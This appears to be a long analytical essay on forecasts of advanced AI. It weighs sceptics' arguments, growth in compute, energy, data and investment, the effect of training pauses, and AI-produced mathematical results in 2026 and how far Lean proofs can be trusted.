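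The general system has to pass a longer and harder Turing test, answer exam questions across many subjects and solve programming problems. It also has to assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, which requires a robot or something close to one. An AI that surpassed every mathematician and AI researcher would not meet this definition if it couldn't build the car. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus timelines have become much shorter even for questions with a robotics requirement.

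### LeCun on the limits of language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, no matter how large they become. These models learn mainly by predicting the next token of a text. LeCun thinks intelligence needs a "world model", which lets a system predict the results of its actions and so plan them. He set out a design for such a system in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In his view, text contains too little information about the physical world. He has estimated that a four-year-old has received about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from all their training text.

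He has also argued that mistakes accumulate as a model writes. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still right at the end is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1%, this gives 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and almost zero for one of 10,000.

The usual reply is that models often find and correct their own mistakes while working through a problem at length, which companies now train them to do before answering. If errors accumulated as the formula implies, METR's time horizons could hardly have grown from minutes to many hours. The mathematical results of 2026 are also hard to reconcile with a strong claim that systems built on language models can't reason.

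LeCun's argument about sensory data is harder to dismiss, but it concerns human-level intelligence in general. A robot or a household assistant needs to know how objects behave. Mathematicians and people who design and run experiments on software need much less of this knowledge, so language models could become superhuman at mathematics even if LeCun is right.

His own dates are not especially late either. In a talk in October 2024, he said his approach would take years to work, "if not a decade", which is well before the Forecasting Research Institute's median. He had not changed his mind about language models by September 2026, when the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

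Many researchers share his view that something new is needed but don't expect a long wait. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews from 1 to 9 October. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those surveyed, 52% said this would take a fundamental breakthrough. But 66% thought AGI already existed (22%) or expected it within two years (24%) or in three to five years (19%), so at least 18% must have held both views. The sample is small, and the survey doesn't show how typical these researchers are.

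### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus, who objected to METR's 50% standard, has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He thinks fixing this will require combining them with systems that follow explicit rules. On this view, longer time horizons don't bring AI much closer to replacing skilled people, because at a 50% success rate someone still has to check all the work to find the failures.

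Low reliability matters less when results are easy to check. Suppose an AI system proves a certain kind of theorem in only 10% of attempts, and a computer checks each formal proof. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, and the checker easily rejects the failures. Real attempts are not fully independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the METR tasks close to its time horizon, and more attempts would not have helped much on those tasks. Still, low reliability is a much smaller obstacle in formal mathematics than in AI research, where a wrong conclusion from one experiment can waste weeks of later work.

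The delay from a stricter standard can also be estimated. METR's formula gives the horizon at 99% success as

h₉₉ = h × e^(−4.6/β)

With Claude Opus 4.5's slope, a β of about 0.58, the 99% horizon would be roughly 2,800 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Closing that gap would take 11.4 doublings, which is almost four years at a four-month doubling time and nearly seven years at a seven-month one. METR doesn't measure 99% horizons, so the formula may be badly wrong at that level. If it is roughly right, accepting Marcus's objection would move a forecast of 2028 to the early or mid-2030s. A later forecast would need another reason, such as a kind of error that doesn't become rarer as models improve.

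Marcus was still sceptical in September 2026, when the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. His judgement was about an existing system, so someone could agree with it and still expect a superhuman AI researcher within two years.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations take up the products and change how they work. They argue that diffusion is slow because workers have to learn new skills, companies have to reorganise, and regulators are cautious where mistakes can kill people. Electricity was slow to change industry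 in large part because factories had to be redesigned around it.

People who expect a speed-up can accept most of this, because their forecasts only require the company that built the technology to adopt it. An AI company doesn't need a hospital's approval or a new law before it uses a model to write code and run experiments. Slow diffusion is therefore mainly a reason to expect later dates for economic effects, and it is compatible with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

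Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that research can speed up as easily as the AI Futures Project assumes. If useful research depends on slow experiments and on feedback from real users, an AI company faces some of the same delays as everyone else. Naam makes a related argument using AI companies' data on their own internal work. The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow from 2027 because of the rising cost of the computing power behind it. These claims are about slower progress, not a harder target, so evidence from inside AI companies could confirm or refute them.

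METR tried to provide such evidence in its November report, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some sceptics have partly changed their views. But Anthropic redacted the most important data, which it called proprietary. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Outsiders who expected slow progress have reason to expect these abilities sooner, but they cannot check the figure that would justify a forecast of 2027.

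### Comparing the forecasts

The table lists forecasts from all three views, with their targets and conditions. Some forecasts give a probability by a certain date instead of a median date.

| Forecaster | Target and definition | Made | Median or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trends continue** | | | | |
| Steinhardt | Mathematics: proves more of five random combinatorics theorems than a typical professor | June 2023 | 50% by 2030 | Past trends continue |
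| Bengio and colleagues | Well-specified software tasks of several days, at 80% success | February 2026 | By 2030 (projection) | Horizon doubles every seven months |
| **Progress speeds up** | | | | |
| Kokotajlo, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Automated coder: a company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI | August 2026 | November 2027 | Development as fast as technically feasible |
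| Lifland, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Automated coder, same definition | August 2026 | January 2030 | Same |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | November 2026 | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI: better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Same |
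| **Abilities come later** | | | | |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI: conversation, language and mathematics tests, and a video game | July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | First general AI: harder tests and assembly of a model car | July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
| Cybernews survey, in Playtech | AGI: many intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | October 2026 | 2029 to 2031 | None reported |
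| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | Every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 | Same |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI: beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | April–May 2026 | 2047 | Panel majority agrees before 2100 |
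| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | April–May 2026 | 2050 | Same |

The median forecasts range from 2027 to 2098, a span of 71 years. Most of that span comes from how the questions are worded, since the medians for the two AI Impacts questions alone differ by 56 years. Without the question about occupations, the span shrinks to 23 years, from 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher to 2050 for the experts' forecast of AGI.

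Differences in definition explain much less of those 23 years than they seem to. The fairest comparison is between TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, because both cover nearly all non-physical work. TED-AI is the harder target, since it has to beat the top experts, while AGI only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional. Yet the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, while the institute's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039.

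The institute's other requirements explain some of the difference. A company might take a year or two to sell such a system at an acceptable price, and the panel might take longer to agree that it qualifies. The experts could also allow for wars, regulation or a deliberate pause, and they answered six months before METR's report. But in August, before that report, Kokotajlo expected a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. These delays are unlikely to add up to more than a decade, so most of the gap is probably a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

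Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and the same definition of an automated coder, but their medians were 26 months apart. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert forecast, found that every group had moved its estimates earlier in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

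## Whether compute, data, power and money keep growing

The forecasts described so far extend a measure of ability, such as a time horizon or an index score. AI systems became more able while companies increased their computing power, data, electricity use and spending, mostly by a factor of two to five each year. Anyone who extends these measures to 2030 also assumes that the inputs will keep growing, or that better methods will make up for any shortfall.

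Epoch AI projected each input in its September 2025 report and concluded that all of them could stay on trend until 2030.

| Input | Past growth per year | On trend in 2030 | Likeliest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training run | 4 to 5 times | 10²⁹ operations, about 1,000 times the largest runs of 2025 | Investors see too little return |
| Computing power of all installed AI chips | 2.3 times | About 65 times the 2025 total | Chip factories and their equipment |
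| Electricity for the largest run | 2.1 times | About 10 gigawatts | Building enough power supply in time |
| Training data | 2.7 times | Possibly more than all public human-written text | The supply of good text |
| Hardware cost of the leading cluster | 1.9 times | About $200 billion | Revenue, and confidence in future revenue |

### Computing power and chips

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) gives two figures for growth in training computation. Its summary projects 125-fold growth by 2030 without hard limits in energy, chips or data, while its main text says that fivefold annual growth would give about a 3,000-fold increase. These may describe the same trend over different periods, since fivefold annual growth gives 125-fold after three years and 3,125-fold after five. But if the 125-fold increase takes the whole five years from 2025 to 2030, computation will grow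 only 2.6-fold a year, which would be a marked slowdown. The 125-fold figure is therefore poor evidence that the past trend can continue.

Part of the past growth in training computation came from longer training runs, which can't lengthen forever. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calculates that if runs keep lengthening 1.4-fold a year, the largest run of 2030 could last 16 months. A competitor who started later with better chips and algorithms would probably overtake it. Clusters will therefore have to grow faster than before to keep training computation growing at the same rate.

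When Epoch AI wrote its report, a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the installed total grows 2.3-fold, that share nearly doubles each year and reaches almost 90% by the end of 2030. A single run could hardly use that much, because companies also need chips to serve their customers.

Chip supply has since grown somewhat faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the installed total grows at that rate, one run would still need a little over half of it by the end of 2030.

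The leading companies have so far avoided this limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operational computing power at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and both growth rates continue, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as chip production does.

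Chip production will be hard to speed up. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that they already take up around half of its most advanced capacity. Once they take up nearly all of it, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML's output may allow chip production to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year, compared with roughly 200% now.

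### Electricity, data and money

Electricity looks less likely to stop growth before 2030. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. To reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2030, the largest site would have to grow 1.7-fold a year, more slowly than power for training has grown in the past. Developers can also split a training run across several sites. Still, a 10-gigawatt run would use roughly as much power as OpenAI expects to have for all its work in 2027.

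National supply is a bigger problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take at least 40%. It adds that companies could pay two or three times the usual price for electricity, because it is a small part of their costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* supports this, estimating that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Delays in permits and construction are harder to overcome with money.

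Training runs may use up the stock of public human-written text before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that images, video and audio could expand the stock tenfold or more, but if data use grows 2.7-fold a year, a tenfold increase would last only about 28 months. It also isn't clear that a model learns as much from video as from an equivalent amount of text.

Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, could last longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers. The model generated trillions of tokens of attempts at those problems. This works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. A shortage of data is therefore a stronger reason to doubt forecasts that AI will do general office work than forecasts that it will be superhuman at mathematics.

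AI revenue has grown faster than the roughly threefold a year that Epoch AI assumed in 2025 by extending the past trend. According to 80,000 Hours, the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026, to around $100 billion a year. Growth was even faster in the spring, when Todd calculated an annual rate of eightfold in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Even if growth falls back to threefold, annual revenue will pass $300 billion in late 2027, well within the range that Epoch AI thought would justify the clusters of 2030.

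Spending has kept pace. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion during the year and still not meet demand. Their investment was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, which would make them more dependent on borrowing and outside investors. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which studied Anthropic's plans, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Todd reports that rental prices for AI chips rose 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year, which also suggests that chips were scarcer than money.

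Money becomes a tighter limit later in the decade. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, continued fourfold growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 gives $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of present world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. If investment stopped growing, companies would still add chips every year, so progress would continue more slowly.

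### Better algorithms as a separate input

Effective compute grows through more hardware and better algorithms, and the two gains multiply. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold.

Estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms vary widely because researchers measure different things. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found the computation needed for equivalent performance fell by a factor of two to six each year, and 80,000 Hours uses a factor of about three. The highest estimates, from 16 to 60, are based on the least computation any model has needed to match an earlier one, and include gains from later stages of training. Developers can reach an existing level of ability with little computation by training a small model on a larger one's output, a method called distillation. The highest estimates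 are therefore weaker evidence of how quickly developers can reach new levels of ability.

Prices are a third measure. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of using a model with a given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware rather than better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that prices for a given benchmark score have fallen fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models.

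If hardware and algorithms both keep improving at the same pace, the choice of estimate makes no difference to a forecast that simply extends abilities over time, but it matters a lot if hardware slows. The table shows how the date of a milestone five years away at the old pace changes if growth in computing power falls immediately from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year. This assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same progress.

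| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute before | Effective compute after | New pace, compared with the old | Five-year wait becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 times a year | 4.5 times a year | 61% | 8.3 years |
| 10 times | 40 times a year | 15 times a year | 73% | 6.8 years |
| 60 times | 240 times a year | 90 times a year | 82% | 6.1 years |

A forecaster who believes the highest estimate has much less reason to worry about chip factories. But all three delays are probably too short, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

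### Why 80,000 Hours expects a turning point around 2030

80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, published its argument in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. It attributes recent progress to larger base models, reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason, longer thinking time and better software for agents. It expects all four to continue until at least 2028. After that, limits on chips and electricity would slow the growth of computing power.

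The supply of researchers also limits progress. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress requires a workforce that keeps multiplying. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no company can repeat that tenfold growth many times. 80,000 Hours expects growth in the research workforce to slow in the early 2030s. Two years' worth of progress would take three to five years if only the growth of computing power slowed, and five to seven if workforce growth also slowed dramatically.

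AI could escape these limits by earning enough to pay for a much larger build-up, or by doing enough of the research itself. 80,000 Hours therefore expects that by 2028 to 2032 AI will either sustain its own progress or advance much more slowly. It gives a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives within the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of other outcomes, including a much longer wait. It says these estimates could easily change by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

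This argument is a reason to concentrate probability on the next few years instead of spreading it evenly over decades. It is less convincing as a claim that there are only two possible outcomes, because 50% more computing power every year would still be rapid growth, and 80,000 Hours itself expects a gradual slowdown. New methods have also arrived every year or two, just as the gains from older ones were running out.

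A slowdown in 2029 would come too late to affect some forecasts. If METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it would already have passed a working year by then. If it doubled every seven months until the start of 2029 and then grew at 61% of that pace, it would reach a working year in about mid-2031 instead of mid-2030.

### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Toby Ord expects the slowdown earlier, predicting "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training, so companies could increase it very quickly. Early in 2026, Ord thought they could expand it about tenfold before it used as much computation as pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), and then perhaps tenfold again. 80,000 Hours reports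 that reinforcement learning now uses most training computation, so companies have probably already made the first tenfold increase.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to use computation. OpenAI's chart for its o1 model shows that 100 times more thinking time raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gain from reinforcement learning was about half as large, so matching the gain from thinking time would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times more computation. Ord thinks reinforcement learning helps largely because models learn to use longer reasoning. A company pays for training once but for reasoning every time someone uses the model, so costs would keep rising with ability.

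Epoch AI accepts much of this but doubts that costs will stay high. A task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later if prices fell tenfold a year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI also considers the figure of 10,000 unreliable, since it comes from a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis, and better training algorithms can make reinforcement learning much more effective. It concedes that prices may fall more slowly in future and that small distilled models tend to be brittle.

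Comparing the cost of models with the cost of human labour is a more direct test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. If half the attempts fail, paying for those too raises the cost to about 6%, excluding the cost of checking the work. The cost of running models is therefore unlikely to stop companies from automating research soon. But this calculation doesn't address Ord's point about training, and growth in 2026 can't disprove a prediction about 2027.

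### What a pause does to a forecast date

Most of these dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. 80,000 Hours gives its odds "absent a major pause", and Lifland and colleagues made a similar exception for their forecast of 2027. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

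A pause that stops all progress delays a milestone by the length of the pause. OpenAI's two-week summer pause would hardly change a forecast, since two weeks is an eighth of a four-month doubling time. A worldwide halt of 12 months would move Kokotajlo's August median for the automated coder from November 2027 to November 2028. Working at half speed for 12 months would delay it by six months.

The delay is shorter if only some of the work stops. If companies halt training and algorithm research for a year but keep installing chips as usual, they lose only the gain from better algorithms. When computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithms add a threefold gain, that loss is about 44% of a normal year's progress. Once the companies have used the new chips to catch up, they reach the milestone about five months late. If research also continues, the lasting delay could be even shorter.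 If only one company pauses, a competitor may reach the milestone first, so the industry is delayed by no more than the leader's head start.

Forecasters can account for a possible pause by assigning it a probability. Someone who sees a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by a certain date without a pause, and a 30% chance of a pause long enough to prevent it, should put the overall chance at 35%.

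## Mathematics, from test scores to open problems

Mathematics is the best available check on forecasting by extrapolation. Steinhardt and Epoch AI made specific predictions about it, and AI companies have reported test scores since 2021. By November 2026, much of what the forecasters expected by 2030 had already happened.

### From school problems to FrontierMath

In 2021, OpenAI tested a model on school word problems that need a few steps of arithmetic. According to Mint, the model scored 55%, while a group of children aged nine to 12 scored 60%. Later models passed much harder tests.

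| Test | What it asks for | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | A few steps of arithmetic | 55% in 2021 | Passed easily in 2023 |
| MATH | Answers to high-school competition problems | 6.9% in March 2021 | 50.3% in June 2022 |
| Hardest high-school competition problems | Answers that need long chains of reasoning | 23% in mid-2023 | 95% by the end of 2024 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Full written proofs | | Gold medals in 2025 |
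| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Answers to research-level problems | About 5% in July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 |

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. In 2024, before Tier 4 existed, Terence Tao called FrontierMath's hardest problems extremely challenging. Epoch AI quotes him as expecting that, in the near term, solving one would take either a specialist or someone like a graduate student in a related field working with AI and algebra software. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

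Models improved much faster on the later tests. The odds of a correct answer multiplied by about 8 a year on MATH, by 16 on the hardest competition problems and by 300 on Tier 4. The Tier 4 figure is very rough, since two fewer correct answers out of 43 would reduce it to about 115. Epoch AI also changed the problems in June 2026, when it issued a corrected set that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in the answer key prevent a model from getting full marks.

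Some of the acceleration probably comes from reasoning training, which works especially well in mathematics because a program can check the answers. Tier 4 also contains only the hardest problems, so its scores might have risen quickly even if ability had grown at a steady rate.

### The open problems of 2026

The next step up from test questions, whose answers are already known to someone, is problems from current research. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had encountered in their own work and solved, but whose proofs they had not published. Thirty expert referees assessed 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing where each came from, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, according to Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

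AI systems were also beginning to solve problems that nobody had solved. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Independent mathematicians checked the proof.

On 1 August, OpenAI followed with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an early version of Astra on problems in fields from sphere packing to quantum complexity. The tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, according to OpenAI. Staff prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then rewrote each argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no unproven steps.

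The $2,000 does not appear to include failed attempts. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said the company had also tried other major problems without success. Tao objected to this kind of evidence in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He said companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave the cost and the amount of human help unclear.

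Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to answer those objections. Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult from 652 open problems. Each AI model had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none.

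Two successes are still remarkable, because Bloom would expect a human solution to any of these problems to merit a paper in a high-level journal. The score may also understate what the models can do. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a proof that took only 18 pages on paper because it cited a deep earlier theorem. Lean's library did not contain that theorem, so the formal version had to derive it from first principles.

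### Navier–Stokes and the papers of October and November

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that this can happen to a fluid that starts at rest if a smooth outside force acts on it. The official prize rules allow such a force, but the proof doesn't settle what happens without one.

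About 10,000 AI agents using an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra found the proof in 88 hours. Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean. OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing a rumour that someone had solved it. The staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents from other problems to this one, and passed useful ideas between groups.

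The agents also had a promising approach to follow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the force they needed was not smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can complete a very hard proof, but weaker evidence that it can find a new approach.

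Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had meanwhile used AI models, including OpenAI's, to solve a related problem about fluids without friction. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved that problem first and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

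On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, far less than Navier–Stokes had taken. This time the company also disclosed how many problems it had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number at about 4,000, so 9% of them led to some claimed result. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which would be about 6% of those attempted.

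The best-known October result concerns the Riemann hypothesis. It says that the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that the real part lies between 0 and 1, and the October paper showed that it is never above 7/8. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called this an intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. The proof of the full hypothesis reported in late November would go much further.

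OpenAI announced three more solutions on 26 October. It published two but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so outsiders can't yet assess the claim.

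On 24 November, OpenAI published a claimed limit on how quickly any exact method can multiply two square grids of numbers, an operation that AI systems perform constantly. The school method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows. In October, OpenAI had claimed methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 2.25, and it now claims that no exact method can have an exponent below 2.25. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, adds that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the best exponent is 2. If the two claims concern the same kind of computation, at least one is wrong.

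On 23 November, Anthropic reportedly published a 70-page proof by Claude of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation. Two days later, Google's research agent Cogentic reportedly produced six papers, on subjects including factoring whole numbers. Both reports come from a humorous blog post, *The Machines Have Done Their Homework* by therandomarchivist, so they need better confirmation.

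### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean's core program checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement is almost certainly true. But Lean cannot check that the formal statement means what its author intended.

For example, the claim that a − b is never negative is false for ordinary numbers, since 3 − 5 is −2. But if someone declares a and b as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) in Lean, 3 − 5 evaluates to 0, because natural numbers have no negatives, and Lean will accept a proof of the claim. The proof is valid, but it proves a different statement from the one a reader would understand. In research mathematics, the same kind of mistake can go unnoticed in a definition hundreds of lines away from the theorem.

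Adamczewski and Bloom guarded against this by fixing the statements in advance. Bloom reviewed the 18 that a computer had translated. Their checking program accepted a proof only if it used exactly the same statement and definitions and added no assumptions. When one company's system writes both the statement and the proof, someone outside the company has to check that the statement matches the original problem. This is fairly easy for the October result on the Riemann hypothesis, because the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the October release as a whole matched the original problems.

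Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model was supposed to translate this argument into Lean, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

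Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in OpenAI's paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version needs five, which makes it a weaker result. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But they say Lean hasn't checked the paper's own argument, so mathematicians still have to referee it. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

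| Result | Checked in Lean | Checked by mathematicians | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August | All ten | Specialists examined at least two and disputed originality, not correctness | How much was new |
| Navier–Stokes, September | The theorem | Still studying the written proof | Whether the written argument is sound |
| 372 problems, October | 42% in full | A small part so far | Whether the statements match, and the results without full Lean proofs |
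| Yang–Mills, October | Nothing public | A private committee is reviewing it | The whole claim |
| Matrix multiplication limit, November | A version without division | No independent review reported | The broader claim in the paper |
| VP ≠ VNP, November | About 73,000 lines of code, reportedly | No independent review reported | Whether the statement and proof are right |

The matrix multiplication entry follows Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche*, which notes that the paper states a wider result than the formal proof covers. Within days of the October papers, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on that scale normal in advanced mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

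### How the mathematics forecasts turned out

In 2023, Steinhardt gave even odds that by 2030 a model would prove more of five randomly chosen combinatorics theorems than a typical professor could. Nobody seems to have run that exact test. The First Proof trial is the closest, and it suggests that AI may already have reached this level, although its seven successes are the combined total of four systems and no professors attempted the same problems. Harder results since then make it likely that today's best models would outperform the professor. If so, they reached this level about four years before 2030, which is consistent with his even odds but suggests that he was too cautious.

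Epoch AI's extrapolation of FrontierMath was fairly accurate. The earliest date it gave was 2027, and models effectively solved the hardest tier in September 2026. The report left open whether models would produce original proofs before 2030, and OpenAI announced the unit-distance result eight months after it was published.

Two Epoch AI researchers made bolder predictions on the organization's podcast in 2025. One thought the most likely outcome was that AI would do most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade, with mathematicians pointing it in the right direction. Something close to that happened with Navier–Stokes, but it took only about a year. They also said that AI might well solve the Riemann hypothesis within five years.

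Mathematicians had mostly expected progress to take longer. Richard Borcherds, a 1998 Fields medalist, guessed in 2024 that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years. When the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz suggested in August 2026 that AI might one day solve the Unique Games Conjecture, a colleague thought she was joking. A claimed solution appeared among OpenAI's papers two months later. Moshkovitz's husband, Scott Aaronson, told Mint that things happen faster than people expect "even when you update on the last thing happening faster than you expected".

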